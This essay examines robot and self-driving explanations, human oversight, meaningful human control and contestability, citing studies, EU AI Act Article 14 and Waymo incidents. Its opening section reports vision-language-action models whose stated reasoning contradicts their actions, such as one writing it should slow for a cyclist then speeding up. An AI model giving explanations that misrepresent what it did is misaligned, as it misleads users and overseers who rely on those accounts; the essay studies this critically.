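Lin and colleagues then trained a model to decide first and explain afterwards, so that the explanation could not influence the decision. This model did better, scoring 74.50% on directions, and the same change raised a robot arm's success rate from 67.1% to 69.2%. Developers who care mainly about performance will therefore tend to choose explanations that play no part in the decision. But the gain may not be worth it, because when the researchers kept the reasoning before the decision and made it shorter and better organised, the direction score was 73.85%, less than one point lower.

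Text that influences an action may still misrepresent it. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning functional if it improves performance and faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. They trained driving models to write a description of the scene, a justification and a manoeuvre before outputting a path. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged whether each step was consistent with the others. In a trial on 100 reasoning texts, it had agreed with the majority of four human judges in 87 to 95% of cases, depending on the step.

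On about 20,000 scenes from German roads, the model's reasoning was consistent throughout in 27.7% of cases before further training. Training for accurate paths raised this to 43.4%. Adding a reward for consistency raised it to 61.4%, but made the path error about 4% larger than training for accuracy alone did. Even with that reward, the reasoning was inconsistent somewhere in more than a third of scenes.

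The researchers also edited hazards such as fires and falling cyclists into 66 scenes. In one, a model wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then sped up. The four models they compared produced both reasoning and a path that suited the hazard in only 4.5 to 7.6% of cases. Foutter and colleagues report a 1.6-fold improvement for their own model, but that is only about five successes instead of three. None of the models had been trained on AI-edited images, so results might differ with real hazards.

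Consistency checks can expose some false explanations, but they can't show that an explanation is true. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly consistent explanation could be a rationalisation, because the model may compute its path without using the text.

### Trust that an explanation has not earned

These error rates matter less where people can tell a good explanation from a bad one, as they can in some settings. *What Did My Car Say?* (2024) reports an experiment in which 232 people experienced simulated rides in a self-driving car that explained what it was doing and why. The driving was the same throughout, but the explanations were either accurate or contained a low or high level of errors. According to *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), average comfort with relying on the car was 4.59 with accurate explanations, 3.48 with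 a low level of errors and 2.71 with a high level. Participants also had less confidence in the car's driving when its explanations contained errors.

If a bad explanation can lower people's opinion of good driving, as that last result suggests, a good explanation might make bad driving look better. The participants could also compare the explanation with the road in front of them, but someone who asks why a robot reversed five minutes ago can no longer see the scene being explained.

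Research on chatbots suggests that people do much worse without such a comparison. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which explanations made users rely more on a language model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. In another study, users who saw explanations in isolation found unfaithful ones as trustworthy as genuine ones. These findings support the objection that fluent explanations gain unearned trust, though the direct evidence does not come from robots.

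Explanations also don't reliably increase trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), people trusted a conventional planning program that produced correct plans far more than a language model, and adding explanations to the language model's plans made no significant difference. Winikoff's participants judged a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. Explanations had no clear benefit, and in some situations a full explanation was worse than none. Answers that addressed a specific alternative did somewhat better.

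*Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) treats both overtrust and undertrust as failures, since people's trust should match how trustworthy the robot is. Explanations should therefore aim for that match rather than for more trust, and an explanation that makes someone rightly suspicious has succeeded.

One way to prevent unearned trust is to restrict what a robot's explanations can draw on. In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026), software first builds a structured narrative from the robot's recorded data, and the language model only has to put it into words. This should give the model less room to invent details, but an auditor still has to compare the wording with the record.

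A robot can also show people the evidence. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) found that after a robot made a mistake gathering information, trust recovered more if the robot offered something users could verify, such as a photo of the workspace and a confidence score. Pessimistic participants cared more about visible correction than about apologies. A delivery robot can't show a stranger a photo of other pedestrians as freely, but it could send the photo to an investigator with the explanation.

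Regulators could also adapt the test that Love and colleagues used. An inspector would stage blocked ramps, lost connections and dirty lenses, ask the robot for reasons and count the false ones. Even at HEXAR's error rate of 7%, a fleet that gave 1,000 explanations a day would give about 70 that contained a false statement. Some of these would do harm. If the robot blames the people at the top of the ramp when the real cause was its outdated map, the wheelchair user may argue with them and never complain to the company. A robot that cannot establish the cause should say so. In the one case where HEXAR chose the wrong explainer, it answered that it did not have enough information, which is better than inventing a plausible reason.

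### What people should be able to tell on sight

Most people who pass a robot will never ask it anything, so some information has to be visible or audible from the start. The lowest level for bystanders in the draft of IEEE 7001 follows a proposed "Turing Red Flag" law, under which an autonomous system should be hard to mistake for anything else and should identify itself at the start of an interaction. Winfield and colleagues give the example of a robot teddy bear that announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. The rule matters more for a clothed humanoid seen from behind or heard through a door than for a wheeled box, which hardly needs to identify itself.

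People can read a recording notice at a shop entrance before they walk in, but by the time they can read one on an approaching robot, its cameras have probably filmed them. The notice can still tell them who holds the images and how to ask about them, but it cannot obtain their consent. A printed notice is also useless to many blind people, who would need a sound or a spoken message. If many robots on a street played these, the noise would annoy everyone else.

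Remote driving raises the reverse of the Turing Red Flag concern, because people may believe they are alone with a machine when an employee is watching through its cameras and steering it. This is a realistic worry with humanoids, many of which still need remote human control. Remote driving also affects what a bystander can usefully do, since a remote driver may understand a shouted request that the software would ignore. A permanent label reading "autonomous" would be false whenever someone took over.

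A light that changes colour with the mode of control would be more accurate. In 2023, Mercedes-Benz obtained permission in California and Nevada to use turquoise lights on its cars to show other road users when the automated driving system is on. On a delivery robot, the manufacturer could connect the light to the channel that carries the remote driver's commands, so that nobody could steer the robot without switching on the light. The public would still have to learn what the colour means, which would be easier if every company used the same one.

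## Human oversight: supervising, overriding and stopping a robot

A coloured light can show the wheelchair user that a remote driver has taken control of the robot on the ramp. It can't show whether the driver has noticed the wheelchair or will move the robot before the waiting cars set off. Companies and lawmakers use the term human oversight for several activities:

- Prior approval takes place before the robot sets out. Someone decides that it may use this route with this version of its software.
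- Live supervision means that someone watches the robot at work or stands by for its requests for help.
- An override replaces the robot's decision with a person's, as when a supervisor steers it off the ramp.
- An emergency stop halts a dangerous movement without putting a better one in its place.
- Review takes place afterwards. Someone examines what the robot did and changes its software, its route or the rules.

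Approval and review give people time to think, but neither can get a wheelchair user out of the road. Supervision, overrides and emergency stops might, if the person in charge understands what is happening and acts soon enough.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, normally the company that develops it, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Whether this duty already binds a particular robot depends on other parts of the Act. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists what overseers must be able to do:

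- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts "in a safe state"

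The provider can build these abilities into the machine or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. Either way, the oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The article sets no reaction time and no limit on how many machines one person may oversee. A company with one supervisor for 20 robots might therefore comply, depending on whether the supervision works.

A stricter rule covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. The deployer may act on a match only after two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for law enforcement, so it might not apply to a police robot that scans a crowd.

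Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that the Act assigns responsibility for it poorly. The provider must make awareness of the bias possible, but the bias arises among the deployer's staff, and both their working context and the system's design contribute to it. The duty is also hard to enforce, because a court would need to know what an unbiased overseer would have decided. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, and that providers and deployers both be accountable for the result. Awareness also seems a weak remedy, because a supervisor who knows that attention drifts on a quiet shift will probably still become inattentive.

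### Meaningful human control

Someone can have every power in Article 14 and still control very little. For example, a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without using judgement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define what else control requires. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. Their account adapts a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their own actions and sets two conditions for control, tracking and tracing.

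Tracking requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts that bear on them, so that it would behave differently if those reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate a failure of tracking with software that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies in photographs. The software gave the right answers by checking for snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

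The robot on the ramp fails in a similar way. It responds to the reason for not hitting people, but not to the reason for keeping the ramp clear. It would have stood there just as long if the person behind it had been able to step up onto the kerb.

Tracing requires that at least one person who helps to design or use the system can understand its capabilities and possible effects. The same person must also be able to understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. They don't have to be in control at the moment of the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time but is still responsible because they chose to drink before driving.

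Neither condition requires a person to operate the controls directly. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes control as the degree to which a system's behaviour varies with its controllers' reasons, instead of as a direct causal link between controller and system. An automatic brake can therefore be under meaningful human control, and having someone at the wheel of a car does not guarantee such control.

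Meaningful control doesn't make a system good. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. The commander is culpable because they have control. A delivery company that knows its robots block ramps, and accepts this to save time, also has meaningful control over them.

Kozlovski (2025) points out in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the account leaves a gap when the relevant reasons do not favour any single action. The robot could wait ten seconds for the people at the top to move, or it could back down the ramp at once and make the wheelchair user reverse too. If neither is clearly better, tracking those reasons does not determine what the robot should do, so someone still has to pick a rule and can be asked why they picked it.

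### The distracted driver and the remote supervisor

The software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg did not meet the tracking condition by itself, because it never detected that she was crossing the road. The car and its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, could meet the condition together only if she was paying attention, and Uber had good reason to expect her attention to lapse.

The crash can be traced partly to Vasquez, whose decision to watch a programme resembles the drunk driver's decision to drink. But Kozlovski, discussing the same crash, points out that a company cannot satisfy the tracing condition by arbitrarily naming the safety driver as the responsible person. That person needs suitable training and a system that makes it feasible to act. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also describe a case where nobody meets the condition. The programmers know the machine's limits but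 assume that its users will take responsibility, while the users accept responsibility but overestimate the machine. Uber came close to this when its engineers suppressed emergency braking and relied on the operator.

A person who remotely supervises many robots may never learn that one of them has a problem. Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery service Baemin, began using robots in one district of Seoul in February 2025, with one remote operator for every two or three. One operator can now oversee more than 20, according to *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026). The company's monitoring system now gives operators a specific task when a robot needs help, instead of having them watch every robot continuously.

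This is a sensible response to automation complacency, because nobody can pay close attention to 20 video feeds. But a person's judgement then affects the robot only after software has detected a problem. If the software treats a robot waiting on a ramp as normal, it sends no request, and the supervisor's concern for wheelchair users makes no difference. Whether such a fleet satisfies the tracking condition therefore depends heavily on the rule for when the software calls a human.

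The 99.2% in Lee's title refers to distance. The robots drive more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so people help with about 56 kilometres. Distance is a poor measure of blocked ramps, though, because a robot that stands still for ten minutes adds no distance. A count of long stops would be more informative.

Supervisors who do watch may also wait too long. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), novices relied on clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. Experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw it failing or working inefficiently. On a pavement, a robot that has stopped may already be causing harm by the time a novice steps in.

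A supervisor's workload depends on how often the robots need help. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes a research robot that drove itself through crowds for almost two hours. On pavements, people had to take over 27 times, or about once every 83 seconds. The researchers think this was partly because the robot could not detect steps going down and sometimes tried to drive off the pavement. Indoors, the takeovers came about nine minutes apart. Someone walking beside one robot can cope with that, but someone remotely supervising 20 of them on pavements would face a new problem about every four seconds. Commercial robots need much less help, but the same calculation applies to them.

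Tracing may still be possible for such a fleet, but it often leads to whoever set the number of robots per supervisor. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss pilots, who should check before a flight whether the aircraft's systems will let them do what they ought to do. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. A remote supervisor should also be able to find out at the start of a shift which hazards the robots can't detect, and to refuse to take on more robots. If the company allows neither, it has less reason to blame the supervisor when something goes wrong.

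### Making an override easy

A person who has noticed a problem still has to take control of the machine. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) studied this with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car stayed at 50 km/h and the drivers could only steer. In every automated trial, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

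The researchers compared two ways of dividing control. In one, the driver and the automation both applied force to the steering wheel all the time. In the other, the automation gave up control as soon as the driver turned the wheel with more than a slight force, and began to take it back after the driver had let go for a second. The more the driver and the automation worked against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Drivers also felt less in control when the wheel resisted them, and more in control when it gently guided them in the direction they wanted to go.

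George and colleagues treat these results as preliminary because all participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community in Delft. The researchers had also told them to expect failures. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether drivers stay alert over months of uneventful driving, but it suggests that an override should take hardly any effort.

### How far people move while someone reacts

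Makers of industrial robots have a standard way to calculate how much time a machine has. A robot that must stop before it touches anyone has to keep a protective separation distance. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, and has been part of the standard ISO 10218-2 since 2025. In simplified form,

S = v_h × (T_r + T_b) + v_r × T_r + B + M.

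Here v_h is the speed of the person walking towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed. T_r is the reaction time before braking begins, and T_b is the braking time. B is the distance the robot covers while braking. M is a margin for errors in the measured positions and for an arm or hand that the sensors detect late.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot moving at 1 metre per second. The robot needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to brake, and the margins add up to 0.2 metres. An automatic system might react in 0.1 seconds, and a remote human in 2 seconds.

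| Part of the distance | Automatic reaction, 0.1 s | Remote human, 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| The person walks until the robot has stopped | 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m | 1.6 × 2.3 = 3.68 m |
| The robot travels before it brakes | 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 m | 1 × 2 = 2.00 m |
| The robot brakes | 0.15 m | 0.15 m |
| Margins | 0.20 m | 0.20 m |
| Protective separation distance | 1.09 m | 6.03 m |

The person and the robot get 2.6 metres closer with every extra second of reaction time. If someone steps out of a doorway two metres from the robot, the robot has to start braking within about 0.45 seconds, which is too little time for even a diligent remote supervisor to intervene.

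The formula is cautious because it assumes that the person walks straight at the robot and never slows down. It was also designed for factories. A delivery robot that kept 1.09 metres from everyone could not get along many pavements, so it has to slow down near people instead. The standards also allow contact if the robot's force is too low to injure anyone.

Two seconds is optimistic for someone doing something else. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton had 26 drivers take over from an automated car in a simulator when there was no emergency. The drivers needed between about 2 and 26 seconds. The median was 4.6 seconds for drivers with no other task and 6.1 seconds for those with one. A delay of 6.1 seconds would raise the separation distance in the example to nearly 17 metres.

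*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (2019), an analysis of 129 studies by Bo Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took back control faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they had been using a handheld device. But these drivers were already in the car, facing the road, while a remote supervisor first has to open the right video feed and work out where the robot is.

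A task therefore needs automatic protection whenever harm can develop in less time than it takes for the responsible person to notice it, understand it and act, and for the machine to respond. The times in this table are rough illustrations.

| Situation | Time before harm | Suitable protection |
|---|---|---|
| A child runs in front of a robot | Less than a second | The robot brakes by itself |
| A humanoid loses its balance | Less than a second | Its controller catches the fall or softens it |
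| A robot blocks a kerb ramp with a wheelchair user behind it | Perhaps 20 seconds | The robot clears the ramp by itself and alerts a supervisor at once |
| A robot waits beside unfamiliar roadworks, out of everyone's way | Minutes | A supervisor chooses the route |
| A company wants to use a new version of the software | Days or weeks | People test and approve it beforehand |

People still decide how the automatic brake works, how early it acts and whether it is good enough. They make those decisions before the robot goes out and revise them afterwards.

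### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Robotaxi companies broadly leave immediate reactions to the car and slower tasks to remote staff. In Santa Monica, a driverless Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour (27 km/h) braked and struck a school pupil, who reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the collision and later directed the car to the kerb. At that speed a car covers 15 metres in two seconds, so a remote human probably could not have prevented the collision.

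Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents answer questions from the driving software, which can reject their advice. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43.

Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars need help, which outsiders don't know. Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies in February 2026, and all of them refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. If each car needed one minute of help an hour, an agent responsible for 43 cars would be busy for 43 minutes of every hour, which is demanding but feasible. If all the cars needed help at once, the last would wait about 40 minutes.

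A similar problem occurred in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark signals, but that a surge of requests for confirmation had delayed the agents' answers. Some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. Average workload is therefore a poor guide to how many agents a fleet needs, because one event can affect many robots at once.

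Markey's office also collected figures on latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent.

| Company | One-way delay | Distance covered at 50 km/h in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, agents in the United States | 150 milliseconds | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, agents abroad | 250 milliseconds | 3.5 m |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 milliseconds, 500 at worst | 1.4 to 1.9 m, 6.9 m at worst |
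| Nuro | 200 milliseconds | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 milliseconds from the car, 80 back to it | 4.2 m and 1.1 m |
| Zoox | 333 milliseconds at worst | 4.6 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures for delay. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That matters most for Tesla, which said its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour (16 km/h). The other companies mainly give advice, often to a car that is already waiting, so a quarter-second delay matters much less than whether the advice is correct.

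The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The software then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles, driven by people, also passed the bus illegally.

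The companies had assured Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. In this case the car stopped correctly, but a human's mistake set it moving again. Markey's office asks whether high latency or the lack of a US driving licence contributed, since half of Waymo's agents work abroad and need only a local licence. But this agent worked in Michigan, and the bus had its stop arms out the whole time. A more likely remedy is to prevent a single "no" from sending the car past when the software has strong evidence of a stopped school bus. The software could require a second agent to agree, or wait until the bus leaves.

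### When standing still is dangerous

An emergency stop is a control, usually a red button, that lets a person halt a machine when other protections have failed. It supplements automatic protection because it works only if somebody sees the danger and reaches the button. The machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors immediately. A category 1 stop brings the machine to rest under control and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop brings it to rest under control but leaves the power on. Emergency stops have to be category 0 or 1.

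An emergency stop can cut a robot's power immediately or bring the robot to a controlled stop first. Either usually works for a robot arm bolted to a factory floor, because brakes hold its joints in place. A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright. If someone cuts the power in mid-stride, the robot falls, possibly onto the person who pressed the button. Stepping into a stable stance and kneeling before switching off would be safer. But that takes a second or two, and someone whose hand is caught in the robot's elbow needs the arm to stop at once. The arms and legs may therefore need to respond differently to the same button.

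ISO has begun work on a separate safety standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies concerned physical safety, where recent work includes control methods that cope with falls and failing hardware.

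Stopping can also be dangerous because of where a robot is or what it is holding. A car that stops on a railway crossing is in the path of the next train. It should enter the crossing only when there is room on the far side, and if it develops a fault while on the tracks, it should keep moving until it is clear of them. A robot that freezes while lifting a patient leaves the patient hanging, and one without brakes drops the patient if it loses power. The robot needs to hold the patient's weight and then lower them onto the bed, and staff should be able to lower the patient by hand if the power fails.

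Robotaxi companies use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it cannot continue. Several told Senator Markey that their cars typically pull over if they lose contact with remote staff. His office observes that this assumes the car can reach the roadside without help. Pulling over can also be the wrong response, as when the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian underneath it while doing so. A car therefore has to check that nobody is under or beside it before it moves to a safer place.

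Designers can handle such cases by defining a safe state for each phase of a task. For the delivery robot, they might have it wait at the bottom of a ramp until there is space at the top, like the car at the railway crossing. This rule would probably have prevented the incident. If people block the top after the robot has started to climb, it should leave by whichever end is free. It should stop on the ramp only if moving either way would hit someone.

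The same approach helps with a lost connection. A stop command sent over a mobile network may arrive late or never, so designers often make a robot stop by itself when it no longer receives a regular signal from the control centre. A network failure would then halt the whole fleet at once, including any robots in the middle of the road. It would be better for each robot that loses the signal to finish crossing and wait somewhere out of the way.

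A stop button on the robot doesn't depend on the network, and a bystander can reach it faster than any supervisor can. But it would not have helped the wheelchair user, because the robot had already stopped. That person needed a way to make the robot move, or at least to get a supervisor's attention immediately.

### Criticism of oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the policy researcher Ben Green examined 41 policies on human oversight. He argued that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that most of the evidence suggests they cannot. Such policies can also do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable and by letting agencies avoid answering for the results, because a human was supposed to catch the errors.

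*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) extends this criticism to the phrase "human in the loop". Humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing, means mentioning human involvement to make a system look safe without saying what the human does. The paper cites a survey of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together performed worse on average than the better of the two alone. Adding a person tended to lower performance when the AI was better than the people, but the combination tended to outperform both when the people were better. A human check on each decision may therefore become less useful or even harmful as robots get better at a task. The wrong answer about the school bus fits this pattern, although a single incident can't establish it.

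Companies can also create the opposite problem by hiding the people involved. During the fieldwork for *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (2026), delivery robots seemed to travel through the streets alone, but human operators were discreetly following them. Restaurant and shop staff also had the extra work of carrying orders outside and loading them. A person on the spot can probably intervene faster than someone at a distant screen, so hiding the operators makes the robots look more capable than they are. Residents might support a larger fleet because of a trial in which an operator followed every robot.

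One reply to the critics is that their evidence mostly concerns software that advises or decides, such as a program that helps an official assess a claim. Wilson and colleagues accept that a robot can have a real control loop, in which a person receives information from its sensors and sends instructions back to its motors. An engineer can measure how long this loop takes and whether the robot follows the instructions. The reply is convincing for a stop button, but less so for a remote agent who answers yes-or-no questions, because that agent's job closely resembles the official's.

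Supporters of meaningful human control can also agree with much of the criticism, since they deny that a person's mere presence amounts to control. But tracking and tracing are hard to measure. George and colleagues note that earlier evaluations relied on crash analyses or interviews that weren't designed for the purpose, and their own simulator study is an early attempt to do better. A company could also adopt the phrase "meaningful human control" as easily as it adopted "human in the loop".

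Green proposes putting the burden of proof on the institution that wants to use the system. It would have to produce evidence that its overseers can do what the policy expects of them, and submit it to public review. Such evidence is fairly easy to gather for robots. An operator could stage blocked ramps and lost connections during ordinary shifts, without warning, and record how many the supervisors deal with and how quickly.

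The test would need to be large. Supervisors who dealt with all of 100 staged failures might still miss about 3% of real ones, since someone with that miss rate has a 5% chance of handling 100 cases without a miss (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). That might be acceptable for blocked ramps, but not for collisions, which need automatic protection anyway. The operator should repeat the test whenever it assigns more robots to each supervisor. If supervisors handle ten robots well but start missing failures at twenty, the regulator has grounds to cap the number, and the operator will find it hard to blame the supervisor on duty for the next accident.

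## Contestability: how affected people can challenge a robot

The powers to supervise, override and review a robot belong to people who work for its operator or regulate it. In a contestable system, the people the robot affects can prompt them to use those powers and get a response that can change the outcome. A company can test its supervisors and hire more of them without giving a wheelchair user who meets a robot on a ramp any way to reach a supervisor.

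Complaints, explanations, overrides and appeals don't by themselves make a robot contestable. The company can thank the wheelchair user for a complaint and do nothing. It can explain why the robot has stopped on the ramp without moving it. A supervisor may override the robot for the company's own reasons, such as a late lunch delivery, without knowing that anyone is behind it. An appeal comes closest, because a reviewer has to reconsider the decision, but it begins only after the decision has taken effect. A contestable system may use all four, but the company must also consider the objection on its merits and give somebody the power to act on it. The challenger needn't win. A reviewer may have good reasons, for example, to refuse a shopkeeper who wants every robot kept off the public pavement outside the shop.

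### Contestability by design

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people contest certain fully automated decisions and have a human intervene. In 2019 the legal scholar Marco Almada argued that intervening after a decision is not enough. A reviewer can correct a mistake only with the authority to change the decision and with information beyond what the system supplied. Designers settle much of this earlier, when they choose which data to collect and how to represent people. Almada therefore wanted affected people to be able to challenge those choices during development, which he called contestability by design. On the ramp, a reviewer whose log records only "obstacle detected" will conclude that the robot was right to stop. Before the launch, somebody would have had to ask whether the log should also record that a person was waiting behind the robot.

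Kars Alfrink, a design researcher at Delft University of Technology, and colleagues combined such proposals into a framework. *Contestable Camera Cars* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2023) describes contestable AI as "open and responsive to human intervention" throughout its life, and requires a procedure that connects the people subject to decisions with the people who control the system. A delivery robot might implement the framework's five system features as follows.

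| Feature | Purpose | Possible version for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Limit what the system can do alone | The robot enters a ramp only if a second program agrees that the top is clear |
| Interactive control | Lets people correct a decision or add information | A passer-by can ask the robot to back up |
| Explanations | Show how a decision came about and why it is supposed to be right | The company says why its robots wait on ramps and who chose that rule |
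| Human review | Gives the challenger a hearing and an answer | A reviewer can change the route or the software |
| Tools for scrutiny | Let outsiders examine the whole system | The company publishes how often its robots block ramps |

Six development practices accompany the features. Before building the system, developers assess the likely harm and make contestability a requirement. They let affected people dispute how the system will represent them, and they test it with those people before launch. After launch, they monitor its effects and treat challenges as evidence of possible faults. Training helps users and affected people understand the system's limits, and outside bodies oversee the whole process.

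The framework synthesizes a small, mostly theoretical literature, so it is better evidence of what scholars recommend than of what works. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) note in *Envisioning Contestability Loops* that researchers have evaluated little of this knowledge with practitioners.

### Camera cars in Amsterdam

The 2023 study was an early attempt to do so. Parking officers in Amsterdam drive cars whose cameras read number plates, and software checks whether each parked vehicle has a permit or a paid ticket. If nobody pays within five minutes of the scan, an inspector checks four photographs for an excuse, such as unloading, and can send a colleague by scooter if unsure. The owner has six weeks to appeal on a website that shows the photographs, with bystanders made unrecognisable.

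Alfrink and colleagues made a two-minute film about a similar, imaginary car that looks for rubbish. In the film, some people avoid the streets because they feel watched. The software mistakes other things for rubbish, and an outdated model sends the collectors to the wrong places. Residents get an explanation, contact the city and argue their case with an official, and together they decide what to do. The city then labels the car with its purpose, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images, and updates the model.

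Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the film to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI and interviewed each of them, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They sorted the answers into 13 challenges. Several concern citizens, who may not know that an algorithm was involved. Even insiders get confused. One team had spoken of a score of 0.8 as if it meant 80% accuracy, when it measured how far two image areas overlap. Other challenges concern the city, which often receives reports but fails to act on them because responsibility is split between departments. It may also be unable to impose new conditions on a supplier until the contract ends, typically after three years.

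The officials worried about what they called reporting inequality. Affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish than disadvantaged ones and get better service as a result. A city that changed its software after every complaint could therefore make the software less fair.

Alfrink and colleagues used the interviews to develop a model with five loops. In the first three, people contest an individual decision, the development of the system or the policy behind it. The other two carry the accumulated appeals back to the developers and the policymakers. Amsterdam concentrated on individual appeals and on participation in development. With only those two loops, the delivery company could apologise for one blocked ramp but would not notice that ramps keep getting blocked.

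The study didn't include the residents who would do the contesting, and none of its participants used a working system. It is good evidence of where officials expect trouble, but it can't establish that contestable systems treat people better.

### Objecting while the robot is still there

A parking fine is comparatively easy to contest. The owner receives it by post and can see the evidence on a website, and the city can cancel it. The wheelchair user gets no letter, has perhaps 20 seconds before the cars set off, and may suffer harm that no reviewer can undo. The OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Injuries and Disruption in Los Angeles* (2026), an AI-generated entry in the intergovernmental organisation's incident monitor, mentions a cyclist with a head injury and a broken collarbone.

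A dispute in West Hollywood shows what a challenge would have to achieve in those seconds. In September 2025, a Serve Robotics delivery robot repeatedly swerved into the path of Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy and was riding a mobility scooter. It then braked suddenly, so they collided. Chaney filmed the incident (Harter, 2025, *A delivery robot's crash with a disabled man sparks controversy*). Serve replied that the robot had stopped "after attempting to cede the right of way" (Inside Edition, 2025, *Disabled Man In Mobility Scooter Upset After Serve Robotics Cart Clash*).

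Both accounts could be true. Two pedestrians who try to let each other past often step to the same side, and usually one of them then stands still. Chaney needed a way to tell the robot to stay where it was, while the wheelchair user on the ramp needed a way to tell it to move. A robot should therefore recognize at least two signals, such as a raised palm or a spoken phrase for "stay there" and a sideways wave or another phrase for "let me past".

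The robot should respond at once, within its safety limits, and show with a light or a sound that it has registered the request. It should also alert a supervisor, who can speak through the robot if it cannot comply. Waiting for the supervisor before responding would often take too long, and supervisors may become harder to reach. Jones (2026) reports in *Coco's new delivery robot is hitting the streets, literally* that Coco's newest model does not rely on remote human drivers and can use streets and bike lanes at up to 13 miles per hour (21 km/h). If no employee is listening, only software can recognise a shouted objection.

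Software that detects refusals will make mistakes, but missing a real refusal can do much more harm than a false alarm. Suppose a robot passes 300 people an hour and wrongly detects a refusal in one person out of 1,000. It will give way needlessly about once every three hours and lose a few seconds each time. If it misses a real refusal, it might leave somebody in the road. Designers should therefore tolerate many false alarms to avoid missing real refusals.

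The people who most need to object may be the least able to give the signal a robot is designed to detect. Speech software may not understand someone whose disability affects their speech, and a blind person may not know which way the cameras face. A large button would help some people, but a person in a wheelchair may be unable to reach it on a slope. The robot should therefore also respond when no one gives a signal. If someone has stopped close behind it and has no way around it, the robot can treat that as an objection.

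People can also contest a machine physically. *The Right to Contestation* (Collins, Redström and Rozendaal) describes contesting an algorithm as a descendant of the repairs users have long made to bad products. The nearest equivalent on a pavement is pushing the robot aside. A manufacturer could fit a handle that releases the wheels only while somebody grips it, so that a passer-by could pull the robot off a ramp and it wouldn't roll away when they let go.

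### Challenging the robot afterwards

People need somewhere to take a challenge after the robot has left. Chaney was heard because his video spread widely. According to Particle.news' *Viral West Hollywood Delivery-Bot Collision With Man Using Mobility Scooter*, Serve attributed the stop to an error in predicting what a pedestrian would do, and promised technical improvements and an Accessibility Council. People whose videos get little attention deserve a substantive response too.

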